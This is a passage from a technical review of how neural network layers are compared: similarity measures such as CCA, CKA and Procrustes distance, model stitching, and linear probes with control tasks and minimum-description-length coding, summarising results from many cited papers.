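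A lower layer may also start out closer to its final form, because fewer randomly initialised layers separate it from the input and CCA ignores any linear mixing that training later changes. Its high similarity early in training may therefore come partly from its position rather than from faster learning. A fairer comparison would also measure how much of the gap between its initial and final forms each layer has closed.

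Morcos and colleagues found the same order in LSTM language models, an older type that processes text one word at a time and updates a stored state. They trained the models on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, two standard English text datasets, and compared each layer during training with its final version. Cosine and Euclidean distance also showed that lower layers settle first, but less clearly than projection-weighted CCA. In a deeper LSTM trained on WikiText-2, the pattern changed noticeably when they used the unweighted mean. The evidence for a learning order in that model therefore depends on treating low-weight directions as noise.

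### Blocks and bands in transformers

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten transformer encoders, the parts of translation models that read the source text, on English-to-German translation. They compared the layers of different encoders on 75,804 tokens from the newstest2013 dataset. The similarity heatmaps looked like a checkerboard because outputs of the same type, attention or feed-forward, resembled each other more than they resembled outputs of the other type.

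Each encoder also rescaled its units separately before every attention or feed-forward part. After this rescaling, CKA showed a checkerboard consistently across encoders, but CCA could not, because the rescaling does not change its scores. In this model, the variance of individual units contained information about the kind of layer, and a measure loses that information when it ignores all invertible linear maps.

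Jiang and colleagues compared CKA with the average cosine similarity between an input's vectors at two layers. They trained DeiT-S, an image transformer with 384 units per layer, on CIFAR-10 and on the much larger ImageNet. Both measures rose as layers got closer to the last one. On CIFAR-10, the cosine heatmap showed rapid change in the early layers and a plateau of similar later layers. On ImageNet, similarity fell quickly with distance throughout the network, and vectors at distant layers were almost at right angles to each other.

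Jiang and colleagues conclude that there is little or no rotation between layers because CKA, which ignores rotations, and cosine similarity, which does not, show matching trends. This is weak evidence, because both measures would also fall with distance between layers if the layers rotated steadily while their content changed. In small GPT-2 models, Oskin found that concept directions turned by about 29 degrees per layer.

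They also prove that the cosine similarity to a later layer must rise with depth, but their assumption in effect makes each representation move in a straight line. Aubry and colleagues found that representations in trained language models follow paths that are far from straight, so the theorem probably describes those models only loosely.

In *How Redundant Is the Transformer Stack in Speech Representation Models?*, Dorszewski, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) studied the speech models wav2vec2 and WavLM, in base versions with 12 transformer layers and large versions with 24. The models had learned to recognise 35 spoken words from the Speech Commands dataset. Besides using CKA and cosine similarity, Dorszewski and colleagues found the eight recordings most similar to each recording at each of two layers, then calculated the share that appeared in both lists.

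All four models had two blocks of similar layers. The first covered about two thirds to three quarters of the depth, and the second usually covered the last four or five layers. CKA and the neighbour measure showed the blocks more clearly than cosine similarity. Dorszewski and colleagues describe all three measures as ignoring rotations, but cosine similarity ignores them only when both layers undergo the same rotation. A rotation between the layers could therefore make the blocks fainter in the cosine similarity heatmap.

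They interpret the blocks as two main processing steps with many redundant layers in each. The results of deleting layers partly support this. They could remove 25 to 42% of the layers without retraining and keep 95% of the original accuracy, but accuracy collapsed when they removed either block entirely. The agreement between CKA and the neighbour measure also makes it less likely that a few high-variance directions created the pattern. But recognising one of 35 words in a one-second recording is a much narrower task than predicting text, so the amount of redundancy may differ in text models.

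## Do similarity scores agree with what layers can do?

Researchers check in several ways whether similarity scores track anything a network can do with its activations. Some test the scores on pairs of layers that ought to match. Others compare the scores with accuracy, or feed one network's activations into another to see whether the second network's later layers can use them. Measures that pass one of these checks often fail another.

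### Finding the matching layer

If two networks differ only in their random starting weights, layer 5 of one should resemble layer 5 of the other more than it resembles layer 2. To test this, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a 10-layer image network on CIFAR-10. For each layer, they found the most similar layer in another copy and counted how often the two had the same depth. They repeated the test on their ten translation encoders, which have 12 attention and feed-forward parts each. Guessing would be right about 11% of the time in the image networks and 8% in the encoders.

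| Measure | Image networks | Encoders, after the residual connection |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6% | 95.2% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% | 87.0% |
| Regression $R^2$ | 45.4% | 36.9% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6% |
| CKA with a distance-based kernel | 99.1% | 98.1% |

The kernel in the last row replaces the dot product of two examples with a number that shrinks as they move apart.

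Csiszárik and colleagues studied CKA because it had worked well on the image networks. But in the encoders' residual stream, which is closer to a modern language model, linear CKA found the right layer less often than any version of CCA did.

Layer width probably explains much of the reversal. The image network's first layers have 16 channels on a 32-by-32 grid, or 16,384 units, and the test used 50,000 images. An unrelated layer of that width would have a mean squared correlation of about 0.33 with any narrower layer by chance, while one with 2,304 units would have about 0.05. CCA therefore tends to give the widest layers the highest scores, whatever they contain. The encoder's parts all have the same width, so chance correlations don't raise one layer's score above another's.

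### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, say that a similarity measure should ignore changes that don't matter (specificity) and respond to changes that do (sensitivity).

The specificity test compared 12-layer BERT models trained from different random starts. Under projection-weighted CCA, the seventh layers of two models were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own model. Under CKA, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than the seventh layer was to layers 4 and 10 of its own model. Under Procrustes distance, they were closer only when compared with layers four or five steps away from the seventh in the same model.

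Ding and colleagues count the CCA result as a failure, but this is debatable in a transformer. Layers of one model share a residual stream, so much of layer 7 is still present in layer 10, and it isn't obvious that a separately trained model should be closer.

To test sensitivity, they deleted directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those of lowest variance. They called the damage detectable once the measure gave a larger distance between the damaged layer and the original than between two models with different random starts. They also trained a linear classifier to recognise the sentiment of film reviews from the layer. It was 80% accurate before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%.

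| Measure | Directions deleted before detection | Sentiment accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time CKA registered the damage, more than half of the classifier's advantage over guessing had disappeared.

These tests depend on intuitions about which layers should be similar, so Ding and colleagues also designed a more quantitative test. They collected many representations and chose the one with the highest accuracy on some task as a reference. For each of the others, they recorded its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy. A good measure should rank the representations by distance in roughly the same order as by accuracy difference. The table gives the rank correlations for BERT models.

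| What varies | Accuracy compared | Procrustes | CKA | Weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and depth | Sentiment classifier | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Random start and deleted directions | Sentiment classifier | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random start of fine-tuning | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Random starts of both training stages | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
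| Random starts of both training stages | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance always scores close to the best measure, and Ding and colleagues recommend it for that reason. High values in the first row are easy to get because classifier accuracy changes strongly with depth, so any score that falls steadily with the distance between layers would get one. When depth is fixed and only the random starts vary, the correlations drop, and in the last row they are close to zero. For image networks tested on corrupted pictures, Procrustes distance and CKA both had correlations of about 0.05.

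The third row complicates the idea of specificity because some of the differences between random starts were differences in behaviour, which a measure should detect. The fine-tuned models performed similarly on ordinary data, but their accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%.

### How a few directions or examples take over CKA

CKA's insensitivity follows from how heavily it weights high-variance directions. Suppose two layers have the same directions but different standard deviations along them, $a_i$ and $b_i$. Then

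$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i a_i^2 b_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^4}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^4}}.$$

If a layer has one direction with standard deviation 10 and 99 directions with standard deviation 1, deleting the 99 small ones removes about half of the variance, but the CKA between the original and the result is still 0.995. The cosine of the Procrustes angle, which uses $a_i b_i$ where CKA uses the squares, is 0.71.

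*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, the 2020 paper on image networks, connects this weighting to a common pattern in heatmaps. Heatmaps of very wide or deep networks often show a large bright square of layers with nearly identical scores, which the paper attributes to one dominant direction that those layers pass along. The layers in the square can still differ a lot in other directions.

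A single example can have the same effect. Two unrelated layers, each with 100 uncorrelated units of variance 1, have a CKA of about 0.09 by chance when measured on 1,000 examples. Moving one example to 20 times the usual distance from the mean in both layers raises CKA to about 0.9, although the layers are still unrelated on the other 999. Transformer states are prone to this because they have a few extreme activations.

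CKA can also change substantially while behaviour stays the same. Csiszárik and colleagues cut a trained image network at a middle layer and inserted a linear map that initially left the activations unchanged. They then trained only this map, with the aim of preserving the network's predictions while lowering the CKA between the map's input and output. CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no change in accuracy. By comparison, the average CKA between separately trained networks that they had joined through fitted maps was about 0.92. The network's later layers evidently still work after changes that strongly affect CKA, such as stretching a direction those layers don't use.

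CKA can also stay high when a layer no longer works with the rest of the network. Rotating a layer's activations leaves their CKA with the originals at exactly 1, but the next layer's weights were trained on the old coordinates, so the network would usually fail. Csiszárik and colleagues also cite other researchers' finding that, in networks trained on several tasks in turn, CKA stayed constant while accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed.

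### Corrections

Small samples bias the score upward because it includes the dot product of each example with itself, which is always positive and so makes any two layers look somewhat alike. An unbiased estimator, which Kornblith and colleagues mention but did not introduce, corrects this by leaving these products out and adjusting the rest. In the example with 1,000 points, it would bring the chance score close to 0 and remove the effect of the lone outlier, but two outliers close together would still dominate the score.

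The unbiased CKA estimator doesn't change the weight of high-variance directions. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared it on brain data with a method that correlates the distances between examples. The two methods' results had a correlation of 0.91 across brain regions, but CKA still gave higher scores to a region where a few components dominate.

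Solving that problem requires a different measure. A distance-based kernel helped in the translation encoders, but its results depended on the kernel's width. With a narrower kernel, the 98% in the first table dropped to 76%. Procrustes distance is another option. Measures that compare only which examples are nearest neighbours ignore variance itself, but they also ignore most of the large-scale geometry.

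### A benchmark with no overall winner

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) runs 24 similarity measures through six tests on text, image and graph networks. Two tests compare the scores with differences in accuracy and in individual predictions between models that differ only in their random initialization. Three check whether a measure can group models by how they were trained: with random labels, with artificial clues that leak the answer, or with altered inputs. The sixth test, on depth, takes layers $i \le j < k \le l$ of one network and requires the outer pair, $i$ and $l$, to score no higher than the inner pair, $j$ and $k$.

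Linear CKA came first overall for language models, eighth for image networks and eleventh for graph networks. No measure did well everywhere. Even in BERT language models trained on film reviews, a measure based on the order of nearest neighbours did better than CKA. Its rank correlation was 0.56 with differences in predictions and 0.14 with differences in accuracy, compared with 0.48 and −0.06 for CKA.

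Results on the depth test depend heavily on the network. In BERT, the rank correlation between similarity and closeness in depth was 1.00 for projection-weighted CCA, 0.99 for Procrustes and 0.96 for CKA. In an 18-layer image network, it was 0.11 for projection-weighted CCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.87 for CKA. Passing the test is fairly weak evidence that a measure is good, because even random updates make layers that are closer in depth more similar.

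Apart from the depth test, Klabunde and colleagues used only the last hidden layer, so their rankings may not hold for middle layers. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) extends the comparison from single layers to whole networks. It tests a new group of measures, based on diffusion between neighbouring examples, against 24 older ones on *ReSi* and a second benchmark. It also treats performance as very dependent on the task.

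### Stitching one network to another

A more direct test is to let one network use another's activations. Stitching joins the first network up to layer $L$ to the second network from layer $M$ onwards, with a small map $S$ in between:

$$F(x) = T_M\big(S(R_L(x))\big).$$

Here $R_L$ is the first network's computation up to layer $L$, and $T_M$ is everything the second network does after layer $M$. Both networks stay frozen, and only $S$ is fitted or trained. The result is the accuracy of the combined network, usually as a share of the second network's own accuracy. (If both parts come from one network and $M$ is deeper than $L$, this amounts to replacing the blocks in between with a linear map.)

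Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching for image networks in 2015. According to Csiszárik and colleagues, Lenc and Vedaldi's map applied one matrix at every location of the image, and the stitched networks were often nearly as accurate as the originals. Stitching at shallow layers could work even if the first network had learned a different task. In 2021, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak successfully stitched networks with very different architectures, such as a transformer and a residual network.

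There are two ways to obtain $S$. Direct matching fits $S$ to the two networks' activations by least squares. Task-loss matching trains $S$ by gradient descent through the frozen second network to make the combined network's final output correct. Only task-loss matching adapts $S$ to the later layers.

Csiszárik and colleagues compared task-loss matching with direct matching on three kinds of image network. They took two copies of each network, trained from different random starts, and joined them at the same layer. Task-loss matching gave nearly perfect relative accuracy at most layers of a 20-layer residual network, and 80% at the worst layer, right after the first convolution. Direct matching did fairly well at many layers but very poorly at several others. At later layers, a rotation worked as well as an unrestricted least-squares map. Wider networks were easier to stitch.

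They also started task-loss training from the least-squares map and tracked both $R^2$ and performance. As the combined network improved, $R^2$ fell. It couldn't have risen, since the least-squares map already maximizes it, but the fall shows that the later layers work best with a different map.

Limiting the map to rank 4, 8 or 16 widened the gap. To see why, suppose the second network's layer has one unit with variance 100 that the later layers ignore and one with variance 1 that determines the answer. The best rank-1 map by squared error reproduces only the first unit, which explains 99% of the variance but reduces the network to chance accuracy. A rank-1 map trained on the task loss would reproduce the second unit instead, with an $R^2$ of 0.01 and perfect accuracy.

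### Is a usable input the corresponding one?

The same example supports an objection to stitching. If a trained map can succeed with an $R^2$ of 0.01, its success doesn't show that the two layers represent the same things. Suppose the second network tells cats from dogs by ear shape, and the layer from the first network encodes only fur. If fur also separates cats from dogs, a linear map can turn the fur encoding into the activations that pointed ears would have caused. The combined network then gives the right answers, although the two layers have no feature in common.

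*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) provides evidence that such cases are common. It compares the similarity of two representations under rotations, scaled rotations and affine maps with their functional similarity, defined as an accuracy ratio above 0.95. Functional similarity became practically certain as representational similarity approached 1, but it was also frequent when representational similarity was low.

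One reply is to keep the map simple. An affine map can't compute a class that isn't already linearly available, so if it succeeds, the first layer still holds usable information in linear form. This conclusion is weaker than correspondence between the layers, and closer to what a linear classifier trained on the first layer would show. Limiting the map to rotations makes it harder for the map to pick out convenient directions and discard the rest.

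Direct matching answers the objection better, because a least-squares map can't be tuned to the later layers. The layers where direct matching worked are therefore Csiszárik and colleagues' strongest evidence for correspondence, even though task-loss matching gave higher accuracy. Training the task-loss map to match more than the correct label also helps. In their main experiments, they trained it to reproduce all of the second network's output probabilities, although training on the true labels led to much the same conclusions.

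A failed stitch is also hard to interpret. Csiszárik and colleagues found that training sometimes got stuck at a poor solution when it started from a random map, but worked consistently when it started from the least-squares map. They therefore treat a stitched network's accuracy as a lower bound on what stitching can achieve.

### Stitching language models at the output

In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana fitted affine maps between the final states of separately trained language models. They matched tokens by their position in the text, used least squares on 4,000 examples for each map, and passed the mapped states to the second model's frozen unembedding. The table gives accuracy on 100 four-option multiple-choice questions.

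| First model → second model's unembedding | First model alone | Second model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B → Llama3-8B | 70% | 58% | 68% |
| Llama3-8B → Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 70% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Gemma3-270M | 70% | 22% | 68% |
| Gemma3-270M → Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 70% | 21% |
| Llama3.2-1B → Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 70% | 28% |

Gorbett and Jana conclude that the first model's capacity limits the result. The third row is also relevant to the objection to stitching. Gemma alone does no better than guessing, so the combination would have done no better either if the mapped states had matched Gemma's own. It did better because the map carried over Qwen's answers in a form that Gemma's unembedding could decode. The map was fitted to activations, so even direct matching doesn't guarantee that the mapped states correspond to the second model's states.

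Generating longer text was harder. Among 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters, quality correlated at 0.90 with how often the two models split a text into the same tokens. This makes sense because a final state mainly encodes a prediction of the next token, which is of little use to a model that divides words differently. People rated the better combinations 3.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.5 for good single models.

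Gorbett and Jana also tried other depths with Qwen and Llama. Accuracy was 0% at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and rose only in the last one or two layers. They take this as evidence that the models share an output format rather than internal reasoning. However, they describe sending the mapped state straight to the second model's unembedding, skipping the blocks that normally follow a middle layer. Llama's own middle states could easily fail if decoded this way, so the 0% results don't show that middle layers are incompatible. A proper test would pass the mapped state through the remaining blocks.

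The paper also reports that the maps fit the training pairs to machine precision at every depth. Such a fit is very unlikely for real states, given about 1.55 million tokens and fewer than 4,100 adjustable weights per output unit. The figure probably reflects how exactly the computer solved the least-squares equations, not how well the map predicts.

Sentence classification is an easier test. Gorbett and Jana trained a linear classifier on vectors from one embedding model (a model that turns a whole text into one vector) and tested it on vectors mapped from another. In 16 comparisons, accuracy dropped by 0.2 to 5.8 percentage points, with a median of 0.5. The maps depended on their training data more than the paper's conclusion suggests. With maps fitted to unrelated text, accuracy on a 14-topic encyclopedia task was 54 to 80%, compared with 99% for a classifier trained and tested on the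 same model's vectors.

### How alike are separately trained language models?

Similarity scores for language models are easier to interpret with a baseline. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares five models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters that separate groups trained on English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. The last layers had a CKA of 0.61 to 0.84 on matched texts, but about 0.18 on average on unmatched texts. The unmatched score includes any similarity that comes from small samples, so the gap between the two scores is better evidence of shared content than the matched score alone. In a separate family of small models, scores on matched texts rose steadily as the training data grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes.

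Shared meaning may not fully explain why different models' representations are similar. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measured the similarity of different models' second-to-last layers on four kinds of text, with 750 examples of each. Ordinary sentences scored highest, followed by lists of real words (0.38), grammatical sentences made of invented words (0.34), and lists of invented words (0.31). Procrustes and linear prediction gave the same order, so the order doesn't depend on one measure's weighting. Models may represent invented words similarly because they respond similarly to spelling, length and position. However, with only 750 examples, chance similarity could account for part of the lowest score unless the measure corrects for it.

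Ordinary sentences had a larger advantage in later layers than in the first. However, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that a higher score shows agreement only in the relations the measure compares. For example, two models can come to agree on which sentences are neighbours while the distances between those sentences remain quite different.

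## What does a linear probe at each depth show?

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun, from the representations at one layer. Researchers train a separate probe at every layer and plot accuracy against depth. The curve shows which layer's activations best predict the property through a weighted sum. Unlike a similarity score, the curve gives no information about what else the layers represent.

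To train a probe, researchers run the network on labelled examples and record the layer's representations. They then fit

$$p(\text{label} \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

by minimising the cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the correct label. Only $W$ and $b$ change, while the network stays frozen. The loss is convex in $W$ and $b$, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, though it can still be slow on ill-conditioned activations. The usual score is accuracy on held-out examples. (A language model's unembedding is a ready-made readout of a similar kind.)

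*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses a typical method for probing language models. It averages the states over a text's tokens and trains a two-class probe at every layer for 50 passes through the data. It then summarises accuracy across layers by the first layer to reach 60%, the layer with the highest accuracy, and the share of layers that reach 60%. For one dataset, the probes must also beat a classifier based only on word frequencies by 10 percentage points, since an averaged state can reveal which words a text contains.

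### The first curves

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method for image networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) credit two groups working on language with having the same idea in 2016.

Alain and Bengio's main example was ResNet-50, an image classifier with 16 residual blocks, trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They pooled each channel over the whole image into one number and trained probes to predict the class.

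| Layer | Channels | Probe error on validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 0.99 |
| Blocks 1–3 | 256 | 0.94, 0.89, 0.88 |
| Blocks 4–7 | 512 | 0.87, 0.82, 0.79, 0.76 |
| Blocks 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77, 0.69, 0.67, 0.62, 0.57, 0.51 |
| Blocks 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41, 0.39, 0.31 |

The error falls after every block except the eighth. Part of the fall may come from the pooling, because probes on deeper layers have more inputs. But the error also falls among blocks with the same number of channels, for example from 0.77 to 0.51 between blocks 8 and 13, so width can't explain all of it. Alain and Bengio found a similar steady improvement in Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, where every probe used 1,000 randomly chosen activations. They were surprised that the improvement was so steady, because training pushes only the last layer to make the classes linearly separable.

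Probes can also find faults in a network. A network with 128 layers of 128 units is normally too deep to train on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but adding a connection that bypassed the first half made training possible. Probes then showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed layers, which the training loss alone would not have revealed.

### Less information, higher accuracy

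A layer can't contain more information about the input than the layer before it. If $h_j$ is a function of $h_i$, then for any property $Y$ of the input,

$$I(Y; h_j) \le I(Y; h_i),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. This is the data processing inequality. It seems to contradict the rise in probe accuracy, but mutual information counts everything that any function could extract, however complicated. A linear probe can extract only what is available to weighted sums.

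Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this distinction precise. Choose a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors, each of which turns $x$ into probabilities for $y$. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average cost that any of them achieves,

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} E\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right],$$

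and usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with predictors that don't have access to $x$:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X).$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ contains only linear predictions with Gaussian noise of a fixed size, it is proportional to the regression $R^2$ times the variance of $Y$. The $R^2$ of a fitted map between layers therefore also measures usable information.

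Encryption is Xu and colleagues' main example. An encrypted message contains as much information as the plain text, but almost none of it is usable by a reader who can't decrypt it. Decryption makes the information usable without adding any.

The same thing can happen inside a network. In the earlier example with two independent random signs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, the best affine map explained none of the variance in their product. A layer that holds the two signs likewise has 0 bits of linearly usable information about whether they are equal. If a later layer holds only the product $x_1x_2$, a linear probe is always right and the usable information is 1 bit, even though the total information about the two signs has fallen from 2 bits to 1. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes such a feature as making existing information more usable without creating any new information.

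In a transformer, the inequality applies to the states of all tokens together. A single token's state can gain information, because attention brings it in from other positions. For example, a probe trained to distinguish the two senses of "bank" performs at chance on the word's embedding but may succeed a few blocks later, once attention has added information from the context. As with fitted maps, a flexible nonlinear probe on the earlier layer can help show whether the information was new or had only become linearly readable, though it may fail only because it had too little data.

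### What a rise implies for the linear map

A rise in linear probe accuracy also limits how linear the relation between two layers can be. Write the later layer as $h_j = Ah_i + b + r$, where $r$ is the unexplained remainder. A probe with weights $w$ on the later layer then has the output

$$w^\top h_j = (A^\top w)^\top h_i + w^\top b + w^\top r.$$

If $r$ is zero, a probe on layer $i$ with weights $A^\top w$ and an adjusted constant gives the same output as the probe on layer $j$ with weights $w$. The best probe at layer $j` therefore can't beat the best probe at layer $i$. Any improvement in the best probe must come from $w^\top r$, which reflects nonlinear computation or information from other tokens. When $r$ is zero, accuracy can still fall if $A$ discards the relevant direction, but if $A$ is invertible, the best probes on the two layers do equally well.

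Razzhigaev and colleagues' linearity score of about 0.99 between neighbouring layers is compatible with a steep probe curve. The remaining 1% could be a direction into which the block writes a new property, and the best probe for that property would then go from chance to perfect accuracy from one layer to the next.

This argument applies to the best possible probes. When data is limited or training penalizes large weights, a linear map can change a probe's accuracy, because the probe needs large weights to use a direction with little variance.

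### Moving a direction to another depth

Researchers often reuse a probe's weight vector at other layers, or add a vector to the states to change the model's behaviour. These two kinds of vector change differently from layer to layer.

Suppose $h_j = Ah_i$ with

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding a vector $v$ to $h_i$ adds $Av$ to $h_j$, so an added vector $(1,1)$ becomes $(2, \tfrac12)$. A reading direction $w$ at layer $j$ corresponds to $A^\top w$ at layer $i$, as in the formula above. To move a reading direction forwards from $i$ to $j$, one has to apply the inverse of $A^\top$, which turns $(1,1)$ into $(\tfrac12, 2)$. The unit that has shrunk gets a larger weight, and the one that has grown gets a smaller one. The reading of the added vector is then the same at both layers:

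$$(1,1)\cdot(1,1) = 2, \qquad (\tfrac12, 2)\cdot(2, \tfrac12) = 2.$$

Using $(1,1)$ unchanged at layer $j$ gives 2.5 and, more importantly, measures a different quantity. If $h_i = (a,b)$, the probe now computes $2a + b/2$ instead of the intended $a + b$. When $a$ and $b$ are independent and have equal variance, these two quantities have a correlation of 0.86. After five such layers the correlation is 0.71, because the unchanged probe depends almost entirely on $a$. If the layers differ by a quarter turn instead, the correlation is 0 after one layer. A rotation moves both kinds of direction in the same way, so the distinction between them matters only when a map stretches or mixes the units.

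In a real network, we may also need different matrices for reading natural states (the least-squares map) and for finding the effect of a small added vector (the Jacobian).

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) tested how well probes transfer between layers without conversion. The probes predicted how strongly a model prefers various options. For every pair of layers, the researchers applied the probe from one layer to the activations of the other and correlated the predictions with the held-out preferences. From layer 26 onwards, a probe from any layer predicted preferences well at any other layer in that range, but transfer between the early and late halves of the network was poor. The probes' weight vectors followed a similar pattern. Within layers 29 to 59, their cosine similarity was at least 0.5, and at least 0.8 between adjacent layers, but the vectors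 from layers 2 to 17 were almost at right angles to the later ones.

The check on predictions was necessary because the angle between two probes can mislead. If two units always have the same value, the weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are at right angles but give identical predictions. The poor transfer between the halves could still mean either that the layers encode preferences in different coordinates or that the early probes rely on different information. Converting the probes with a fitted map before testing them would help to distinguish these explanations.

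*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) used a learned alignment between models, not between layers of one model. The probes came from Qwen-7B, and the alignment to Qwen-2.5-14B used no labels from that model. The table gives the average AUROC for five safety-related concepts. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

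| Source layer in Qwen-7B | Layer 12 of the 14B model | Layer 24 | Layer 36 | Layer 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.815 | 0.872 | 0.850 | 0.633 |
| 14 | 0.838 | 0.929 | 0.914 | 0.858 |
| 21 | 0.821 | 0.916 | 0.911 | 0.855 |

Probes from the middle layers transferred well to a wide range of depths. Probes from layer 7 did poorly on the last layer, and on every layer of Mistral-7B, where they scored between 0.59 and 0.63. Alignment therefore doesn't remove all the differences between early and late layers.

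### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe has its own trainable weights, so high accuracy may reflect what the probe has memorised. In a part-of-speech task, for example, it could learn to recognise each word and output its usual tag.

Hewitt and Liang measure this with control tasks. They give every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, then train the same kind of probe to predict these tags. Because the tags are random, the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

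They tested ELMo, a pre-transformer language model with an embedding layer and two recurrent layers. On the first recurrent layer, a linear probe had 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A neural network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units had 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. This more powerful probe was far better at memorising random tags but barely more accurate on real ones. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most common way to limit a probe, did not consistently improve selectivity.

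Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. These are the results for linear probes:

| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent layer | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

By accuracy alone, layer 1 is slightly better than layer 2, and layer 2 is hardly better than an untrained layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from layer 1 and that the probe uses it as a shortcut. They say that layer 2 is more selective under every probe they tried, but in their own results, a bilinear probe trained to find each word's grammatical parent had a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2.

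*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes tested, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The tags are random, but each word always gets the same one, and the representations encode the word. High control accuracy can therefore come from the layer as well as from the probe.

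Researchers have since adapted control tasks to test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning help it recover the answer when inserted into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must detect more than position.

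### Measuring the effort as well as the accuracy

Probes can reach the same accuracy on two layers even though one layer requires far more data or a more complicated probe. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given a layer's representations.

Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the representations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a small first block of labels at a fixed cost of $\log_2 K$ bits each, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its probabilities to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. They retrain the probe on all the labels so far and continue. If the blocks end at $t_1 < \dots < t_S$, the total cost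 is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right).$$

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and a probe on layer A gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 after 100 examples. Encoding the first 100 labels takes 100 bits, and the other 900 take $900 \cdot 0.152 \approx 137$ bits, for a total of 237. If a probe on layer B needs 500 examples to become equally good, the total is $500 + 76 = 576$ bits. The final accuracy is the same, but the property is easier to learn from layer A.

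Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the embedding layer, the probe predicted random tags more accurately than real ones, but the code length for the random tags was far greater in bits. Code length was also more stable than accuracy across random seeds. Layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 with one seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and lower accuracy with another (97.38% against 97.48%), but the order of their code lengths stayed the same. A second version of the method, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights,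 gave similar results.

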